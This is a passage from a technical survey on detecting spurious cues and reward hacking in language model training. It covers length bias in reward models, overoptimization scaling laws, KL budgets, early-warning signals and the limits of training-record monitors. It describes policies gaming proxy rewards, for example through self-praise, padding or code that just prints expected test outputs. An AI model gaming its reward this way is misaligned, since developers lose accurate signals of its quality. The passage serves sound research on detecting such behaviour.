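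$$\frac{\text{influence of the cue}}{\text{influence of the core feature}} \approx \frac{\|v_s\|^2\,(n_{c,s} - n_{c',s})}{\|v_c\|^2\,n_c}$$

where $\|v_s\|$ and $\|v_c\|$ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature in the input, $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ count the examples with the cue in that class and in the other one.

Suppose there are 1,000 waterbirds, 950 of them over water, and 1,000 landbirds, 50 of them over water. If the background is twice as strong a feature as the bird, its influence on the output is $4 \times 900/1000 = 3.6$ times the bird's. If the bird's influence counts as 1, a waterbird over water gets an output of about $1 + 3.6 = 4.6$. A waterbird over land gets about $1 - 3.6 = -2.6$, because the land pushes the output the other way. The two photographs have the same label, but their outputs are far apart, so we can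 tell which birds lack the cue without knowing what the cue is.

Their method, SPARE (for "separate early and resample"), uses this gap:

1. Train the network on the ordinary data for an epoch or two.
2. Within each class, group the examples into clusters according to the network's outputs. A standard measure of how well clusters separate decides how many there are.
3. Give each example a weight that is larger the smaller its cluster.
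4. Train on batches drawn with those weights, so that waterbirds over land turn up more often.

The usual yardstick is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and cue the network handles worst.

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Ordinary training | SPARE | Clustering after epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits | Color | 0.0% | 83.0% | 2 |
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird | Background | 62.6% | 91.6% | 2 |
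| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 47.7% | 90.3% | 1 |
| UrbanCars | City or country car | Background and a nearby object | 28.4% | 76.9% | 2 |

The problem was again not visible in average accuracy, which reached 97.3% on Waterbirds with ordinary training. These four results overstate how well the method would find an unknown cue, because Yang and colleagues chose the epoch by comparing the clusters with a validation set already labeled for the cue.

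They also ran SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, where nobody had listed the cues in advance, and looked through the clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8 the insect class had visibly split into insects on green leaves and the rest, which explained why the network was mistaking so many frogs for insects. After labeling the backgrounds by hand, they found that SPARE's clusters had caught 92.8% of the examples without the cue, compared with 78.8% to 85.4% for three earlier methods. Finding unlisted cues is closer to what a team training a reward model would need, though someone still had to look at the pictures. The standard measure for choosing the number of clusters is only defined for two or more, so SPARE would also split a class that had no cue.

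### When the cue doesn't come first

Prediction depth and SPARE both depend on a period in which the network has learned the cue but not much else. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested whether this period always occurs. They built artificial data from strings of +1s and −1s. One set of positions determined the label, and another determined a cue that agreed with the label, for example, 90% of the time. This let them set the difficulty of the label and the cue separately.

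With *parity* functions, which multiply all the relevant positions together, the network learned the cue early and the core feature much later, which is the order the detectors rely on. With *staircase* functions, which can be learned one position at a time and have learning curves more like those of real data, the network learned both at the same time.

Qiu and colleagues then ran SPARE and an older method, Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly and treats the examples it gets wrong as the ones without the cue. They compared the examples each method flagged with those that actually lacked the cue, dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. If 100 examples lack the cue and a method flags 200, including 90 of the 100, it scores 90/210, or 0.43. Both methods did well on the parity data. On the staircase data and a harder set of stacked images, neither reached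 0.5, and retraining on the flagged examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. The researchers argue that the popular benchmarks happen to contain cues much simpler than the core feature.

They also found that a cue slows learning of the core feature. Once the network has learned a cue that agrees with the label in a share $q$ of examples, the gradient on the core feature is multiplied by $4q(1-q)$, which is 0.36 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 0.04 for one that is right 99% of the time. When the correlation was strong, the network kept the cue in its internal representation even after it had learned the core feature, so finding a cue inside a network is weak evidence that the network still depends on it.

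LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved when a cue comes to dominate in one small problem. Each input is a string of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (the XOR function), so neither value alone predicts the label. The third value is the cue, and it matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The network has one hidden layer, both layers train at once, and every step uses a fresh batch.

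The theorem assumes that $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer, so exceptions to the cue become vanishingly rare. It also assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate $\eta$, a wide enough hidden layer and batches considerably larger than $d$. Under these conditions, after roughly $\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the network is right on almost every example that fits the cue and wrong on almost every one that doesn't. Without the cue, the network would have learned XOR with about the same amount of training.

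Early in training, within about $\log\log(d)/\eta$ steps, the third value alone decides nearly every prediction. Until then, the cue and the XOR signal grow at similar proportional rates, but the cue has a head start that increases with $\sqrt{d}$. After that point, the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so they contribute very little gradient and the XOR signal stops growing.

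If exceptions to the cue are less rare, the outcome can be different. In simulations with 100 values and a large enough $\lambda$, several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500, while others still tracked the cue. In an idealized single-neuron version, the signal grows at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, so cutting the exceptions from 10% to 1% makes growth more than four times slower. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that a method like Just Train Twice has to wait until the network relies on the cue, because before then its mistakes do little to identify the examples that lack it. If the network can later learn the core feature, waiting too long would also be a mistake, and nobody training on real data knows in advance when either point will come.

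### How much of a learned reward is length

Length is the best-studied cue for reward models. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of preferences, then trained policies against them with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after training. Any gain within a bin could not be due to longer answers.

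| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Human annotators | Upvotes | AI-generated pairs |
| Mean answer length before and after (tokens) | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
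| Accuracy of always picking the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The estimate that 2% of the gain on WebGPT came from something other than length is uncertain, because training made the answers so much longer that few length bins held both old and new ones. With a stronger KL penalty, there was more overlap and the estimate was 15%, which still attributes most of the gain to length.

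In the length-only experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a reward for getting close to a target number of tokens. Simulated annotators liked the results about as much as those of normal training. Training for length evidently changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged just 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. The KL penalty may account for the difference by keeping the policy from padding its answers with repetition.

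A sign of this had already appeared while the reward models were being trained. After each epoch except the first, Singhal and colleagues recorded the margin by which the chosen answer in each pair outscored the rejected one, then averaged the margins for each pair. For most pairs the average was close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. When they grouped the pairs by average margin, they found that the more confidently right the model was, the more often the chosen answer was the longer one. Where the model was confidently wrong, it had mostly scored the longer answer above the shorter one that annotators chose.

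The model therefore seems to have learned mostly from a small set of easy pairs. On WebGPT, annotators chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, close to the 55% in the bicycle example, yet the reward still had a 0.72 correlation with length. A team could compute the same per-pair averages for any reward model in training and read the most confident pairs to see what they have in common. Singhal and colleagues already knew to check length, though, and an unfamiliar cue might be harder to recognize.

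Balancing the data had limited success. Removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often eliminated the correlation on WebGPT, but accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

### Measuring and removing the bias since 2025

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, measured length bias by splitting test pairs according to whether annotators had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. A reward model built on Gemma2-9B was right on 80.9% of the pairs where they had chosen the longer answer and 47.6% of those where they had chosen the shorter. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 80.7% and 56.9%. Any team with a held-out set of preferences can log these two accuracies while the reward model trains, and a widening gap would be a simple warning of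 length bias.

To remove the bias, they trained a small second network to predict the reward from length alone, and penalized the reward model for matching its predictions. The two networks trained alternately, eight steps at a time. The gap for the Qwen model narrowed to 73.6% against 65.7%, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The fitted curve of reward against length rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so methods that subtract a fixed amount per token would correct long answers too much or short ones too little. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assumes no particular curve. It sorts answers into bins by length and penalizes differences in the distribution of rewards between bins. The same penalty can target other cues that a developer can name, such as agreeing with the user.

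These corrections can do harm, because longer answers are sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of reducing the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. It also warns that removing one bias can shift the optimization toward another cue that correlates with quality. Correction can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a model to pad correct answers to math questions to an average of 477 words without making them wrong. An older reward model preferred the padded answers, while some state-of-the-art ones penalized them.

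Tests for such biases have become more realistic. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces 1,000 pairs of real, unedited chatbot answers in which people preferred the shorter or plainer one. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead looks for signs of bias in the reward model's latent space.

Training curves can show signs that a model is learning a shortcut. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a policy learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the software logs how often and by how much the policy favors the chosen answer. Developers often make such pairs cheaply by taking the chosen answers from a strong model and the rejected ones from a weak one. If the two models' answers differed only in quality, the curves should resemble those for pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports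 a substantial gap between the two sets of curves and attributes it to other systematic differences between the strong and weak models' answers. The policy can learn to tell which model wrote an answer, which improves its curves but not the answers it generates.

### Why a policy is harder to monitor

A policy can still learn a shortcut even if its reward model passes all of these checks, because the checks use answers that resemble the preference data and the policy may start to produce different ones. The checks also apply only to scorers that the team trains itself. A test suite isn't trained, and a team that prompts an existing language model as its judge usually has no access to that model's training.

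Running the detectors on the policy itself raises other problems. Prediction depth needs a class for each example, and a policy that writes a 300-word answer doesn't assign one. The policy may also have little left to learn about the cue, so there may be no period when a simple pattern first appears in the early layers. Qwen3-4B, for example, could already write self-praise on request, so reinforcement learning mainly had to change how often it did so.

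The bigger difference is that a policy generates its own training data. SPARE's formula depends on how many examples contain the cue, and in Waterbirds that number is large and constant. In a policy's rollouts it starts near zero and grows as the shortcut spreads, so at first there are hardly any examples with the cue to separate from the rest. There is also no known early window in which to look. The classifier experiments found their cues within a few passes through a fixed dataset, whereas some of the CHERRL shortcuts took hold only after hundreds of steps. A team would have to repeat the check on fresh rollouts throughout the run.

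## What reward, loss and KL curves can show

The easiest signals to check are the curves that training software already plots: average proxy reward, loss and, if enabled, KL divergence. To tell whether they reveal a shortcut, we have to compare them with the gold reward, which we can't measure in an ordinary run. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found a way to measure it.

### A synthetic gold reward

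Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human annotators with a large reward model. The experiment went like this:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward.
2. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
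4. They optimized a policy against each proxy and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

They optimized using either reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, or *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers.

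With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Two formulas describe the curves, with $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves and differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.

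Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone would prove little. But they settled on the formula for best-of-n sampling using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. They didn't test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

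### Finding the peak

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gain at the peak is $\beta d^*$. For best-of-n sampling the peak is at $d^* = \alpha/2\beta$.

In an invented run with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at $d^* = e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The table also shows a second run with $\beta = 0.35$. In both, the proxy score equals $d$, because the proxy scores in the experiment eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$.

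| KL (nats) | Proxy score | Gold reward, β = 0.4 | Gold reward, β = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.13 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 | 2.24 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 | 2.09 |
| 150 | 12.2 | −0.03 | 1.51 |

The two runs have the same proxy curve, but the gold score peaks at a KL of 20 nats in one and 41 nats in the other. By 150 nats, the first policy has lost all of its gold-score gain, while its proxy score is still rising. Neither peak shows up in the proxy scores, and estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ requires gold scores.

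Plotting the proxy score against training steps doesn't help find the peak. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, $d$, grew roughly linearly. The proxy score would therefore rise at a steady pace before, during and after the peak. Gao and colleagues also couldn't find a formula that fit the proxy scores satisfactorily.

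A few early gold scores aren't enough to predict the peak reliably, because its position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. In the example, a $\beta$ of 0.45 instead of 0.4 would move the peak from 20 nats to under 12. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, $\log d$ is zero and the formula gives a gain of $\alpha$ whatever $\beta$ is, so measurements near that point can't locate the peak.

The gold score's smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts, and on a single prompt the score can move erratically. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, it was a pothole, and both scores were higher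 than for the sponge.

### Why the gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for answers whose noise happens to be high. The gold reward therefore still rises, but by less than the proxy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after extra length has stopped helping. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. On this account, a cue can start as a reliable sign of quality and become a shortcut partway through the run, even though the proxy has not changed.

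*Predictable GRPO* (2026) shows that a well-behaved reward curve can fail to reveal signs of reward hacking. It models GRPO training in closed form, with the training reward approaching a plateau. Two of the language models, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, showed signs of hacking when they trained with groups of four answers. The signs appeared only in a comparison of the training reward with a held-out reward, which lagged behind throughout.

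### KL as a budget

A team can set a limit on KL divergence if it has measured the gold reward in earlier runs with the same method and reward model, because it then knows roughly how far a policy can move before the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so a limit measured on a small policy might carry over to a larger one. However, they tried only those two sizes, and the limit changes with the reward model.

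The KL at which the peak occurs also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve a similar gain, so 10 nats may be well past the peak for best-of-n sampling but well short of it for reinforcement learning.

A KL penalty is one way to enforce a KL budget. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold reward, so a team comparing runs by proxy score might choose the penalized run for no good reason. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

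Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should let the policy move further from its starting point before true reward peaks. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance and the coefficients stay the same, the peak moves to $k$ times the original $d^*$. Because $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, two rounds would move the peak in the example from 20 nats to 80. This is an extrapolation from the fitted law, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

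A budget limits how far the policy moves but doesn't tell good movement from bad. A policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither reward, which uses up KL for nothing. It can also learn a harmful shortcut very cheaply. When self-praise goes from 1% to 10% of rollouts, the cue itself adds only about 0.14 nats:

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.01} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.99} \approx 0.14$$

When the cue-driven behavior appears in 50% of rollouts, it has added 1.6 nats to the KL. If the KL moves 20 nats over the whole run, nobody could pick out that contribution on the curve.

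### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same hump, with quality rising and then falling as KL divergence grew. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven penalty weights, which produced different KL divergences. In place of the gold reward, they used the models' win rates against the dataset's summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

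The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning described this curve well, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. With loose KL constraints, the best checkpoint often came a quarter of the way through one pass over the data. The smallest model began deteriorating almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

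For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy at picking the preferred answer was closely related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within each model size. The probability of the preferred answers often falls during this kind of training. Rafailov and colleagues found that some decrease accompanied improvement, and that the win rate dropped only when the probability fell too far.

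They also tested a version of DPO that corrects for length. The correction changed how the win rate varied with KL but didn't remove overoptimization, and may have made it worse. At low KL divergences, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one. Correcting for length, the best-known cue, evidently left other cues for the policy to learn.

Rafailov and colleagues tried to predict each model's implicit reward from the length of its answers. Length explained more of the reward for smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They suggest that models with less capacity or tighter KL constraints rely more on simple features. A strict KL limit may reduce overoptimization overall, but length could account for a larger part of what the policy learns.

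### How the budget depends on the preference data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. In their model, each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the policy has to find good answers using $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats. If a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the gain $\Delta$ has the upper limit

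$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The square root appears because the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. With a KL budget of $K$ nats, the policy can choose among roughly $e^K$ answers. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which $2pM$ on average are relevant to the prompt, and they provide no information about the rest. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, further movement can't raise the limit and only exposes the policy to the proxy's errors.

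The safe KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data adds at most about 2.3 nats. A team that doubles its annotation spending and then doubles its KL budget would greatly exceed the safe budget, unless its old one was far too cautious.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The peak gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse, at 0.571 and 0.803. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but the advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies.

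The experiments measured the height of the peak, so the rule for setting the budget rests mostly on theory. They also used best-of-n sampling and reweighted stored answers instead of training a policy live. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently, so its budget in nats would be different. The value of $p$ is also unknown for real prompts. The result is more useful for adjusting a budget a team has already measured than for choosing one from scratch.

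### Combining the curves

Several signals combined in a statistical model might give a warning that none of them gives alone. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) tested this on policies about the size of GPT-2. It compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and counted a change as reward hacking if the proxy score rose while an AI judge's score fell. It then used logistic regression to try to predict those changes from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including KL divergence, proxy score, answer length, repetition and the judge's score.

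The method ranked a hacking case above a non-hacking case 82% of the time. At the threshold Abahana used, it caught 79% of the hacking cases, but five of every six alarms were false, because only 6.6% of the changes in the test set were hacking. The training and test sets also shared prompts and runs, so the figures don't show how well the method would work on a new run.

The strongest predictor was a high earlier score from the judge, which isn't one of the ordinary training curves. It may reflect little more than chance, since an answer that gets an unusually high grade will probably get a lower one next time. The labels may also largely reflect chance. In the setting with the most hacking, both scores changed in 120 cases. The proxy rose and the judge's score fell in 37 of them, while the other three combinations occurred 26, 27 and 30 times. If the two scores moved at random, each combination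 would occur about 30 times.

### Rising variance and autocorrelation

A team could look at how a curve fluctuates rather than at its trend. Ecologists and climate scientists have long studied *critical slowing down*, a change in fluctuations that can precede a sudden shift such as a population collapse.

Picture a ball resting in a bowl. If someone nudges it, it rolls back quickly when the sides are steep and slowly when they are shallow. Near the bottom of a bowl with curvature $k$, a disturbance shrinks as $e^{-kt}$. As the bowl flattens, $k$ approaches zero, disturbances last longer, and random nudges pile up. For measurements taken at intervals of $\Delta t$, with random nudges of variance $s^2$,

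$$x_{t+1} = \phi x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \phi = e^{-k\Delta t}, \qquad \text{Var}(x) = \frac{s^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

Here $\phi$ is the *lag-one autocorrelation*, often written AR(1), which measures how closely each fluctuation resembles the one before. If $\phi$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. Both $\phi$ and the variance can rise while the ball is still in the bowl, so they can give advance warning.

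Rising variance and autocorrelation give early warning only when a state gradually loses its stability. The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* contrasts this with a jump between two separate valleys. Each valley can stay steep-sided right up to the jump, so neither measure has to rise beforehand.

In the two-behavior model, if the bonus is positive, the log-odds of the cue rise from the first step. No barrier has to weaken first, so the spread of the cue isn't a loss of stability either. A KL penalty pulls the cue back toward its starting rate, but under the natural gradient the strength of that pull stays the same throughout. The curve looks abrupt only because a rare behavior is multiplying. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the exploitation of the planted biases in CHERRL as gradual.

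Slowing down might occur in one case, where self-praise at first loses more reward by lowering quality than it gains, and that loss shrinks as training goes on. Training would suppress the cue less and less strongly until the gain exceeded the loss, and fluctuations in the cue's prevalence would last longer as that point approached. These fluctuations would be hard to see, though. With a prevalence of 1% and 512 rollouts per step, sampling error alone is about 0.44 percentage points, nearly half the prevalence. Because that error is independent from step to step, it would push the measured autocorrelation toward zero.

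The variance of the reward has other problems. In the two-behavior model, a bonus adds the most variance when half the answers already contain the cue. If the reward is pass or fail and a share $q$ of rollouts pass, the variance over all rollouts is $q(1-q)$. Plotting this variance adds no information because a team can calculate it from the average reward.

### The phase-transition claim

In *Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming*, a report on the researcher's own website, Chauhan (2025) claims that critical slowing down predicts reward hacking. The method tracks the hacking rate at each of five difficulty levels, subtracts the trend, and raises an alarm when the autocorrelation in a sliding window exceeds 0.7. Chauhan reports warnings 700 to 2,800 steps before onset and no false alarms.

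The evidence is weak. The table of onsets covers training up to step 10,000 but doesn't identify the runs behind it, so the numbers may come from a simulation. The only figure that Chauhan labels as real training data shows a 50-step run with a single random seed. The variance of the reward was 0.177 when the model earned reward only for the final outcome and 0.0018 when it earned reward for individual steps. If the outcome reward was pass or fail, a pass rate of 23% or 77% would produce the larger variance without any hacking.

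The reported accuracy also comes from few cases. The table has four training methods at five difficulty levels, and hacking appears in eight of the 20 combinations. The alarm caught only one of the three cases under ordinary outcome rewards, where a team would most need it, and all five under the other three methods. It raised no false alarms in the 12 combinations without hacking, but with so few combinations the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

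Even if the result replicated well, the alarm would be hard to use because it takes the hacking rate as its input. Teams usually can't measure that rate, and a team that can is able to watch it rise directly. Subtracting the trend imperfectly could also create high autocorrelation once the rate has started to climb, so the alarm would be detecting the shortcut's spread rather than predicting it.

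*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used the term "phase transition" earlier, for sudden changes in behavior as agents get larger. Pan and colleagues trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty rewards and found such changes in four cases. In one, an agent controlling a car had to help traffic merge onto a highway, with average speed as its proxy reward. Small agents merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which kept highway traffic moving fast. These jumps occurred between agents of different sizes, so they don't show that hacking arrives suddenly during a single run. They thought the jumps came with little warning, so they proposed looking for anomalies in the finished policies.

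Tests in other fields give reason for caution:

- *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) simulated a system that suited the theory. With the threshold set to catch 90% of real transitions, rising variance gave false alarms 49% of the time.
- *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) showed that researchers who pick out records ending in a collapse will often find rising indicators even when the collapse was pure chance.
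- *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning of the collapse of honey bee colonies.

A convincing test on reward hacking would therefore include many runs that never hack, and would report false alarms at each detection rate. CHERRL could supply such runs, because researchers can train the same model with and without the planted bonus. They would need to repeat each kind of run several times, because the first time a policy samples a rare cue depends on chance, which could change when hacking starts.

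The post on capabilities proposes recording the loss on a fixed set of examples over a window of training steps and measuring whether those losses begin to move together, as they might when the model learns something that affects many examples at once. This signal doesn't depend on critical slowing down alone. It worked on several known transitions, including *grokking*, in which a network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training data. The tests didn't include reward hacking, and they mostly used runs where a transition was known to occur. The losses also may not reflect the cue if none of the chosen examples is sensitive to it.

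### When a faulty check favors wrong answers

Analyses of noisy verifiers take a more direct approach and derive when wrong answers will spread. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, consider a pass-or-fail check that accepts correct answers at one rate (the true positive rate, TPR) and wrong answers at another (the false positive rate, FPR). If a share $w$ of the policy's answers is wrong, GRPO changes that share at the rate

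$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

where $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the outcome. A check that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.6. Wrong answers then die out, though more slowly than with a perfect check. If $J$ is negative, they take over.

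Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on separate problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. The boundary at $J = 0$, which they call a phase transition, separates runs with better checks from runs with worse ones, rather than marking a moment within one run.

Within a run, $J$ can change as the policy learns which mistakes pass. Suppose the check above accepts every wrong answer that uses a certain trick, and 1% of the wrong answers use it at first. $J$ is then about 0.59, and the run appears safe. But trick answers pass more often than correct ones, so from the start they become more common relative to correct answers. $J$ reaches zero when they make up 86% of the wrong answers, and the reward can rise the whole time. A pass rate above 90% would be suspicious only to a team that had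 measured how often the check rejects correct answers.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies this kind of systematic error. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas systematic ones can stop or reverse progress. The worst outcome, a collapse in true performance, can occur when the trick is easy to learn and conflicts with doing the task properly.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when a rising reward hides falling correctness. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers it accepts, and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correctness is $a(1-h)$, so it falls while the reward rises if

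$$a\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{da}{dt} > 0$$

For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the reward curve rises by ten points. But the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 54% to 49%.

Two effects determine whether wrong answers become a larger share of the answers the verifier accepts. First, the more wrong answers the verifier accepts, the more they contribute to the gradient. Second, what the policy learns from correct answers can also change how often it produces accepted wrong ones. If the updates that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favor accepted wrong answers over correct ones, learning the task helps the shortcut spread. If those updates favor correct answers over accepted wrong ones, they can outweigh the first effect.

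Moya and colleagues then prove a limit on every monitor that uses only the training record, which they define broadly to include all prompts, answers, rewards, probabilities and gradients. They compare two worlds with the same verifier and the same policy. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other some are wrong. Training never uses the true correctness labels, so the records in the two worlds have the same distribution. Any monitor will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

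The proof covers monitors that assume nothing about which answers are correct. A person who reads a rollout and sees that the code just prints the expected test results is using outside knowledge, and so is a team that decides in advance to treat a sudden growth in length as suspicious. Such assumptions can work well, but no one can confirm them from the training record. Moya and colleagues instead add *audits*, which check whether particular accepted answers are correct. In their experiment with a language model, the verifier's reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits of some answers reversed the decline.

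## Checking the reward against a second measure

A monitor can get around the limit that Moya and colleagues proved by using a second measure of the same answers, on the assumption that its errors differ from the proxy's. If two scorers each give the gold reward plus a bias and noise of their own, the difference between their scores is

$$r_1 - r_2 = (B_1 - B_2) + (\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2)$$

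Subtracting the second scorer's reward from the first's cancels the gold reward they share, so better advice about bicycle chains doesn't change the difference. If the first scorer adds 0.2 for bullets and the second adds nothing, the average difference grows from 0.01 to 0.18 as bulleted answers go from 5% to 90% of rollouts. If both add 0.2, the difference stays at zero and doesn't reveal the cue.

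Besides using a second scorer, researchers have compared the policy with a trusted one, an answer with a reformatted copy, a full chain of reasoning with a shortened one, and late rollouts with early ones. In each case, we need to ask which errors the two sides share.

### Ensembles of reward models

The easiest second scorer to build is another reward model trained on the same preferences with a different random seed. A group of such models is an *ensemble*. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference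 pairs. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

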